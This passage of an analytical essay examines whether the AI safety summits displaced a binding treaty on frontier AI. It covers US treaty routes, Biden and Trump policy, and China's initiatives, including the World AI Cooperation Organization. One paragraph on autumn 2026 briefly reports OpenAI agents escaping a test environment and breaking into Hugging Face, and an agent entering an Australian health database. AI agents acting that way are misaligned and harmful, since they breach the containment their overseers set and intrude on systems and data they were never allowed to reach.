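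The press release lists no serving minister or diplomat among the supporters. The nearest is Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. He called the proposal "feasible, practical, and achievable", and said that the only thing missing was political will in leading technology powers such as the United States and the European Union. Critics of the summits can cite his view of the proposal's feasibility as evidence that a treaty was possible. But his remark about political will suggests that the treaty was blocked before the Bletchley summit, unless a differently designed summit could have created that will.

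Treaty drafting had hardly begun. Tolga Bilge, a mathematics student and competitive forecaster who led the letter, had also led work on a model treaty that the press release called a "first attempt" at a concrete blueprint. A second draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), followed in November. It proposed a moratorium on training above a set threshold and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's text. It also noted "few attempts to draft concrete proposals" despite wide interest in the subject. No government publicly sponsored either draft.

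### What the British hosts wanted

The British government had a narrower aim than the letter-writers. According to Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it feared that powerful models due in 2024 might have capabilities that even their developers did not understand. Britain told the Security Council that the summit would consider the risks of AI and decide how coordinated action could reduce them. In September it published five objectives, which covered a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for further cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research on testing, and a showcase of AI's benefits. None of them mentioned a treaty or an agency.

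In a speech on 26 October, Sunak defended inviting China, saying that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. He hoped for the first international statement on the nature of the risks. He was cautious about regulation, arguing that a government should not rush to write laws for something it did not yet fully understand. That caution made him unlikely to sponsor binding international rules, despite his comments about the IAEA in the spring.

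His choices on form and guests were consistent with each other. Britain had less than five months to prepare the summit, and Washington and Beijing both had to accept any opening-day text beforehand. The quickest way to get their agreement was to describe the problem and leave each government to deal with it. Under the declaration, countries would build their "respective" policies and act on frontier risks through existing international forums and further summits, which implicitly excluded a new institution. The hosts also kept bias, misinformation and job losses off the main agenda because they thought other international processes were better placed to handle them, although the declaration did mention the first two.

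Inviting China may have weakened the text, a drawback that critics seldom consider. Britain might have got a more demanding text from a smaller group of allies, as the separate statement on testing models suggests, but a treaty among allies would have left out the country that many advocates most wanted to bind.

Britain and its closest partners had already chosen a voluntary approach elsewhere. The G7 group of rich democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, a few weeks before Sunak announced his summit. Its main results appeared on 30 October, the same day as the treaty letter. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* lists a leaders' statement, guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code had the most substance, but it was voluntary, addressed to companies, and placed no duties on the seven governments.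 All seven endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two days later.

The summit cannot have caused a preference that these governments had already shown in May. A critic could answer that the G7 process was another distraction, and that the real obstacle was the habit of agreeing to voluntary texts, of which Bletchley was the most visible. But this gives up the claim that the summits were the obstacle.

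### Whether the summits diverted effort

Almost no published work argues the displacement claim in full. Chatham House comes closest, although it mainly blames the great powers. It complains that the meetings "chug along" without reaching international agreement, and advises people who want better governance to "carve out their own spaces" before a crisis arrives. The rest of the case must be inferred from what governments and advocates did.

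Part of the argument is that officials had limited time. Guterres told the Security Council that there was a "huge skills gap around AI in Governments", and if few officials understood the subject, those who spent the summer on a communiqué had less time for anything else. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that any of these officials would otherwise have worked on a treaty.

There is better evidence that the summits drew advocates' attention. The treaty campaigners asked for their working group at Bletchley, although it was not on the agenda. The Ditchley scientists timed their statement for the summit. Before Seoul, CFG's *AI safety recommendations South Korea* urged the signatories of the summit declaration to prohibit certain long-term planning agents, AI systems that pursue distant goals, until developers could fully control them. Campaigners kept bringing demands for binding rules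 to meetings designed to produce statements, perhaps because no better forum was open to them. The General Assembly was meeting in New York in autumn 2023, but it could adopt a mandate only if a government proposed one.

The third cost is that an easy success can reduce the pressure for stronger action. Delegates from 28 nations had agreed to work together to contain potentially catastrophic risks, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (2023). A reader could easily conclude that governments had the risks under control, and a minister had little to gain by telling them otherwise. The size of this effect is impossible to measure, but calls for something stronger continued. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, found that their number was increasing.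 In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). They wanted it to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

The summits' defenders say much the same. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems, and that regular meetings had turned talk into firm commitments. They feared that other forums would draw political attention away from the summits, while critics feared the reverse. They also reported that the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act had built on the summit commitments. This links voluntary promises to binding law, but only in the EU, and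 a treaty would have to reach much further.

The memo is not neutral, since one of its main authors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. But its contributors also include Bengio and Yi Zeng, who had signed the treaty letter. According to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation. Even so, two of the most prominent people to ask for a treaty in 2023 were willing to help improve the summits a little over a year later, which would be odd if they thought the summits had prevented one.

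Others expected the summits to lead to firmer institutions. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, written in late 2024, described the goal as a "largely voluntary agreement" on how to assess and reduce risk, and suggested that American politics would affect whether the commitments became "something more binding". Belfield was more hopeful, and sketched an International AI Agency that could grow out of the AI safety institutes and the summits in five phases. The institutes would test frontier models and form a network, governments would agree safeguards at the summits, and the agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. He pointed out that the nuclear regime had taken decades, and wrote that "the first steps" towards one for frontier AI "have already been taken".

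The plan has run into trouble in his third phase. The summits were supposed to produce the safeguards that an agency would later monitor, but neither Paris nor New Delhi produced any. A first step that nobody follows up begins to look like a substitute for the later ones, whatever its makers intended. But this criticism applies to 2025 and 2026, and it doesn't show that a treaty was on offer in 2023.

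Public records can miss treaty ideas that governments raised only in private or decided not to raise. Diplomats usually sound one another out before they propose anything formally, and a government that expects a refusal often never asks. If a foreign ministry raised a treaty with London in the summer of 2023 and the British replied that November would be a better time, the exchange would not appear in a UN transcript or a press release. In the six months between the release of ChatGPT and the announcement of the summit, when there was no summit to wait for, no government publicly proposed negotiations on frontier AI. For the months that followed, the evidence that could show whether the summit held back proposals is in government files. Britain's normally reach the National Archives after about twenty years.

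## What the United States said and signed

Any treaty on frontier AI would have depended on the United States more than on any other country. Tanner and colleagues report a 2026 estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15 per cent for China. A minister who wanted negotiations in 2023 would have had to consider what President Biden might accept and what he could get through Congress.

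### Biden's pledges and orders

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House said it would work with allies on an international framework. The twenty governments it said it had consulted about the pledges did not include China.

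Biden's executive order of 30 October went further by creating a legal duty. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. The campaigners whose treaty letter appeared on the same day also wanted a threshold of computing power, but they wanted states to forbid training above it.

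Biden's aims for other countries were more modest. The order made the Secretary of State responsible for efforts towards a strong international framework on AI, and the first method it listed was to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those of the American companies. This is probably the best public record of what his administration wanted from other governments two days before Bletchley, and it does not call for a treaty.

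Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park. She accepted that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, but argued that present harms could feel just as existential to their victims, such as an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She said that some technology companies would put profit first without regulation and strong oversight, and she called for legislation. She presented a new American AI safety institute and a non-binding declaration on military uses of AI, which about thirty states had joined. She also promised to work with allies on new international rules and norms. The word "rules" gave foreign ministers an opening, but none took it up in public.

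The administration was also restricting China's access to the technology, and two weeks before the summit the Commerce Department tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Governments can negotiate with a rival while trying to hold it back, as American presidents did with the Soviet Union, but Biden's officials would have had to defend both policies to a Congress that much preferred restrictions to negotiation.

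### What Congress would have allowed

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all hundred attend. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in 2023, so Biden would have needed at least 16 Republicans.

Senate approval of a binding AI treaty would have been difficult but possible. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American manufacturers supported it. On AI, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal published a joint plan in September 2023 for an independent body to license advanced models. But they also wanted export controls to keep those models out of China, so their plan is weak evidence that either would have voted for a treaty that included China. Senate approval can also take years. The United States signed the Council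 of Europe's convention on cybercrime in 2001, and the Senate consented to it in 2006.

Even a majority of ten or twenty votes in the Senate may not be enough to approve a treaty. In December 2012, senators voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of what it needed. The Senate had passed the North American Free Trade Agreement by the same margin in 1993, which was enough for the United States to join because President Clinton had not submitted the agreement as a treaty.

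Clinton used a congressional-executive agreement, which needs ordinary majorities in both houses instead of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can also make an executive agreement without a new vote if it rests on his own constitutional powers or on powers Congress has already given him. These agreements are not treaties under American law, but they are equally binding on the United States under international law. Presidents have used them for more than 90% of the country's international agreements since the Second World War.

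Each route would have allowed something different in 2023:

| Route | Approval needed | What it could have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Almost anything, including a cap on training and foreign inspections |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Much the same, if Congress also passed the laws to carry it out |
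| Executive agreement without a new vote | The president alone | Only what existing law already let him do |

Republicans controlled the House, which had no speaker for three weeks in October 2023, so the middle route was hardly easier than a treaty. Biden's realistic choice was to act alone. President Obama had done this in 2013 with the Minamata Convention on mercury, which the United States joined without a Senate vote because federal law already allowed the government to comply. On the same basis, Biden could probably have promised other governments regular consultations, warnings of serious incidents and test results from the new institute. He might also have been able to promise some of the information companies reported under his order, subject to the statute's confidentiality rules. But he could not have promised to ban large training runs, license models or let foreign inspectors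 into private laboratories, because no statute gave him the power.

In 2023, Biden therefore had the legal authority to join a modest framework convention but not the treaty that campaigners wanted. This is an inference from how earlier presidents used executive agreements, and no American official tested it in public.

Such an agreement would also have been easy for a later president to abandon. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement of 2015 without Senate approval. Trump took the United States out, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so by then foreign governments could see that an AI agreement he signed without the Senate might last only a few months.

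### From Seoul to Vilnius

The Biden administration kept endorsing non-binding texts in 2024. In March the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. American diplomats had drafted it and collected more than 120 co-sponsors, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind only make recommendations. In May the United States endorsed both the leaders' declaration and the ministerial statement at Seoul. The ministers planned to work on risk thresholds, which is the closest American officials came to accepting a shared international standard for frontier models. The new network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco that November, about two weeks after Trump won the election.

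The United States did sign one binding text, the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It signed in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, alongside Britain, the EU and several other states, after American negotiators had helped to loosen the convention's terms. The signing shows that the Biden administration did not object in principle to a treaty about AI. But the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it contains no limits on frontier models. Biden left office without asking the Senate for its consent, so the United States did not take on the convention's main duties during his term.

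### Trump's refusals and one endorsement

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty that rested on it. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, complained about European rules that burden American firms, and cautioned governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, plainly meaning China.

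American officials gave no detailed reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, so Vance's speech is the closest thing to an explanation. In it, he objected more to the content of the rules than to the existence of international ones, and he asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. He proposed no forum or draft, however, and probably meant that other countries should regulate as lightly as the United States.

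Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected every attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. He repeated this in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (The Star, 2026). On the same day the United States and India issued a joint statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A day later the United States was among the endorsers of the summit declaration.

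The two moves are consistent if the administration objected to institutions and duties but not to statements. *Global AI governance at a crossroads* (Nawar, 2026) argues that Washington refused the Paris statement because it "opened the door to supranational constraints" and accepted the New Delhi one because it stayed soft. The texts partly support this, since the New Delhi declaration omits the UN dialogue and scientific panel that governments backed at Paris. But Nawar overstates the danger, because the UN dialogue cannot make rules. The United States attended that dialogue when it met in Geneva in July 2026, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

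American domestic policy was moving in the same direction. Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Biden's order had not required licences either, but it had required developers to report to the government. Unless Trump requires companies to tell the government about their models, he can hardly promise to share that information with other governments.

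### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026 the administration had a new reason to reconsider. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. France called a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on frontier AI for 23 September. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

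Six days later Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, the companies promised to monitor their own models, set up a team to check that monitoring, and accept outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The columnist concluded that "self-regulation is now American doctrine".

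The accord closely resembles Biden's July 2023 pledges. In both cases a president gathered the leading companies and announced promises that no court could enforce. The 2026 promises on auditors and boards are arguably more demanding. But in 2023 the companies said their pledges would last until regulation replaced them, and Harris called for that regulation a few months later. Trump instead offered his accord as an alternative to regulation.

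American officials also turned down a much smaller, nonbinding form of cooperation. France, which held the G7 presidency, spent September and October trying to set up a high-level group of the seven governments to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the Senate in Paris that the United States would not join a statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official, speaking anonymously, called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe's report, adds that France means to try again in December. The request to wait suggests that the refusal may not be final, though it may equally have been a polite way to decline.

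On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held an international meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined remotely, as cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reported. Trump's June order had given the Treasury a leading part in the early-access scheme. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call, which is non-binding, but the American government seems not to have done so. Around the time of the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Renata Dwan and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wrote that neither the United States nor China had backed the main earlier safety initiatives, which may include the Paris Call.

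Between the two meetings, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The newspaper notes his usual argument that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

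The Trump administration will sign agreements with friendly countries on securing AI, but it resists agreements to restrain the technology. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

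The UN and Barbados held their AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and had planned no negotiated outcome, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Secretary-General ended the summit by asking states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Gill had stressed that this framework was not a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a pledge from Washington.

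### Constant refusal or a lost opening

This record can be read as a single policy expressed in two tones. No American administration has endorsed a binding international text on frontier AI. The preference for soft law also predates the summits, since Trump's first administration backed the non-binding AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019. Biden's order of October 2023 is the best evidence for this reading. He issued it when public alarm was at its height and was willing to put legal duties on American companies, but he still chose voluntary commitments for other countries.

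The rival view is that 2023 and 2024 were a real opening for a binding treaty, which closed when Trump won the election. The best evidence for this view is that the United States signed a treaty at Vilnius. The Biden administration also accepted the Seoul plan on thresholds, built a network of institutes that could have tested models against them, and said repeatedly that voluntary promises were a beginning. Trump's officials have refused a working group among seven allies. That is a difference of substance, and anyone who calls it a change of tone has to explain why the same government would sign the treaty and refuse the working group.

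The Biden administration had a small opportunity to make a binding international agreement on frontier AI in the less than fifteen months between Bletchley and Trump's inauguration, but never did. Its binding measures either applied only at home or dealt with something other than frontier AI, and its international texts on frontier AI were all voluntary. The public record suggests that, if Biden had wanted to, he could at most have made a light agreement on reporting and consultation without the Senate. Trump could have abandoned it in 2025, as he abandoned the executive order.

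He may have wanted more, or less, than he said. Officials speak in public to Congress, companies and allies at once, and they rarely reveal a concession before someone offers something in return. Anyone who relied on Kratsios's speech of 23 September 2026 would have concluded that the United States was not interested in any international arrangement on AI, yet within days Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Public support for an agreement can mislead too. In 2000 Clinton signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but he advised his successor not to send it to the Senate.

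The missing evidence would be instructions to American negotiators before Bletchley and Seoul, or a legal memorandum on whether an AI agreement needed the Senate's consent. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House papers in January 2030, though he can restrict some of them until 2037 and classified papers may take longer. If the papers show that officials considered a binding text and dropped it because a summit was coming, critics of the summits will have the evidence they now lack. If the papers show that officials dropped it because they did not expect 67 senators to vote for it, the summits made little difference to American policy.

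## What China said and signed

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Chinese officials have built on it since. China went further than Biden's executive order of the same month by supporting discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It also wanted AI to stay under human control at all times, testing based on a system's level of risk, and a stronger voice for developing countries.

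Alongside these proposals, China objected to exclusive groups of countries and to the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports the day before. The Chinese text was presumably ready by then, but China has repeatedly made the same complaint since. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi criticised American, and partly European, restrictions on advanced chip exports, according to the Italian daily La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

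The initiative was a list of principles, and China did not follow it with a request for negotiations. In autumn 2023 it could have asked the General Assembly for a committee to design the institution it supported. China's own resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024, was about capacity-building. It had more than 140 co-sponsors. With that much support, China could have put a treaty mandate on the agenda, though it might not have won one.

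### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak warned that some sessions might suit only like-minded countries. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and told the opening session that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. China endorsed the declaration, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. China's endorsement was a diplomatic achievement for the hosts, but the declaration required little of China.

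China seems never to have publicly explained why it did not join the Seoul ministerial statement in May 2024. One possible reason is its bad relations with the United States, as Biden had raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods a week before the summit. But China had issued a declaration on AI with France on 6 May, so it was still willing to issue joint texts with Western governments. The hosts had also kept China out of the leaders' session, which may have made it reluctant to endorse what ministers agreed the next day.

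Another possible explanation is the content of the ministerial statement. It was the only summit text that set governments a task on frontier risk with a deadline, and the only main text open to China that China did not endorse. This is consistent with a government that accepts descriptions of danger but avoids work programmes. However, one case is thin evidence. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the list of endorsers, and no one has suggested that their absence was strategic.

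China endorsed the statement from the Paris summit, where Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing represented Xi, and the New Delhi declaration a year later. Around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. The Paris and New Delhi texts required even less of China than the Bletchley one, so its signatures are poor evidence that it is willing to accept rules. They do show that China kept taking part, including in Paris, where the United States refused to sign.

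### The plan of 2025

In July 2025 China published an action plan at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) opens by describing AI as an "international public good that benefits mankind". Most of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. On safety, China proposed a system for testing and evaluating risks, shared information about threats, and emergency responses. It also backed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. China addressed these proposals to governments in general, set no deadlines, and made no promise about what it would do if others declined.

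Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. He warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own AI plan, which aimed at American dominance of the technology.

Chinese experts have gone further than their government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led a study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation that China initiated. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax, among others. The study argues that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders, and calls for a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities and real authority. It also blames export controls for reducing the room for cooperation. Yi Zeng had signed the treaty letter of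 October 2023, so although the study does not commit the government to anything, it is evidence that a supporter of binding rules can work on the subject inside a Chinese institution.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

For a year after Li's proposal, no country formally announced it would join. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in autumn 2025, when the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note. In June 2026 China was still inviting all parties to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

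The 29 countries that first signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the Asian signatories. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total has since reached 38. Of the members these reports name, only China has companies that compete with the leading American laboratories.

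WAICO membership does not always mean siding with Beijing. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, a few weeks before the signing. India is in Pax Silica but has stayed out of WAICO.

The agreement is a treaty because governments used it to create an intergovernmental organisation and then followed treaty procedures to join. Chinese officials use a word that translates as "agreement", while *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) uses "treaty", but the title makes no legal difference. China put the text to its legislature, as it does with important treaties. On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement signed in July in a one-sentence decision (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). Russia accepted it by government resolution, which some states use instead of ratification. The Russian foreign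 ministry then had to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original text and records who has joined.

China gave its approval only 113 days after signing. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), explained the speed by saying that cooperation on AI governance could not wait and that developing countries had too little say in it. The speed also matters for the feasibility claim. The need for domestic approval is unlikely to stop the Chinese leadership from joining a treaty, whereas Biden would have had to win over the Senate.

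It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date it took effect, but gives the same date for the Russian resolution, so it may have confused the two. Earlier that month, Chinese officials had spoken of moving the organisation towards actual operation. If the agreement did take effect then, it probably required very few ratifications, because China was the first to approve it, less than three weeks before.

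The official accounts describe the organisation's purpose but include almost nothing about what its members must do. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents it as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and equitable". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the post-Soviet communications body RCC, includes wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives. According to Клерк.ру, the organisation will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and teaching, and use AI in industry and medicine.

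Founding agreements usually oblige members to follow rules on voting and money, and oblige the host country to protect the organisation's staff. WAICO's agreement may do the same. But neither Xinhua's nor China Daily's account of the signing mentions a duty to test, license or limit models, or to admit inspectors. On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

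Russia told the Security Council in July 2023 that it opposed supranational oversight of AI, so its decision to become a founding member also suggests that the organisation cannot inspect laboratories. On the available evidence, the agreement does not limit frontier AI at all. Members could give the organisation safety work later, since "safe" is among its stated aims, but they would need a further agreement to turn that work into duties for developers.

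Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That description fits the initiative's proposals on development and representation. But the initiative also proposed talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI, and WAICO is a separate organisation with its seat in Shanghai.

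### What binds China

The table compares China's public positions with its obligations.

| Subject | What China supports | What binds China |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | The UN as the main channel, and talks there on an institution to govern AI | No duty specific to AI |
| Capacity-building | Help and wider access for developing countries | The WAICO agreement, once in force, as far as its articles create duties |
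| Human control | AI always under human control, and human decisions on the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing; these are political statements |
| Testing of models | Risk levels, evaluation and shared information about threats | Chinese law only |
| Limits on training, and foreign inspection | No proposal in the 2023 initiative or the 2025 plan | Nothing |

China regulates its own AI developers. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public are responsible for what their systems produce, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content. These laws are stricter than anything the US federal government has imposed, but they mainly govern services and content, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. The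 government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control, which is closer to the concerns of the Bletchley summit, but it is non-binding guidance. China can change all of these rules without the consent of other countries.

Inspection would be harder for China to accept than for most countries. To enforce a cap on computing power, inspectors would have to count the chips in Chinese data centres, and American officials would learn from the count how well their export controls were working. Chinese officials have not cited this concern, but any government in their position would think of it.

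In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU called for mandatory safety testing and asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. China had supported discussion of a similar institution since 2023. It may have objected to the forum or the other signatories, but it passed up a chance to back verification publicly.

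### The talks with Washington

China and the United States have also discussed AI with each other, mostly through their heads of state. Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. They agreed only that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. Press reports before the meeting had suggested that they would ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads.

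The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. China's choice of lead official suggests that it treated AI more as part of its relations with Washington than as a technical problem. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

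One specific restraint came out of these years. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China agreed to this bilaterally two months after it declined to endorse a document with similar language, backed by about 60 countries, at a conference on military AI in Seoul. The Lima statement is not binding, and neither government offered a way to verify compliance. It probably required no change in Chinese practice.

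Trump and Xi discussed the subject again during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held about eight hours of preparatory talks in New York. According to The Tribune, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about incidents. China's statement called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

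The two governments have not said what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. It argues that without a threshold, nobody knows when to use a hotline. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to call Beijing about the July attack on Hugging Face.

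The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November was the obvious occasion for the promised exchange, because Trump was going to China anyway. It is uncertain whether officials held the exchange, and there is no known result, neither a definition of an incident nor a further commitment from either side.

### If Washington had led

Some of this record supports the view that Beijing would have joined a treaty if the United States had proposed one. In October 2023 China's formal position on an international institution was more favourable than America's. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit run by a close American ally, agreed to talks when Biden asked for them, and accepted the nuclear statement after American officials had pressed for it. It also signed the nuclear test-ban treaty on the same day as the United States in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it,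 which suggests that it matches Washington's commitments but won't exceed them.

The rival view is that China gives up nothing by supporting rules while Washington refuses them. The Tribune makes a version of this argument, describing Beijing as content with the rhetorical high ground "while conceding nothing on capability". The best evidence for this view is what China did with its own initiative. It never proposed a mandate for the UN institution it said it supported, and it used its influence in the General Assembly for capacity-building. When it was free to write a treaty without American objections, it wrote one about cooperation and access.

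WAICO shows what China wants when the United States is absent, but it shows little about what China would accept if the United States were bound too, since no government would cap its own laboratories in a treaty that left its main rival free. China's silence on inspection also shows little, since Washington never offered to open American laboratories in return. Both views predict almost everything China has done since 2023. They differ on how China would have answered a serious American offer, which no American president made.

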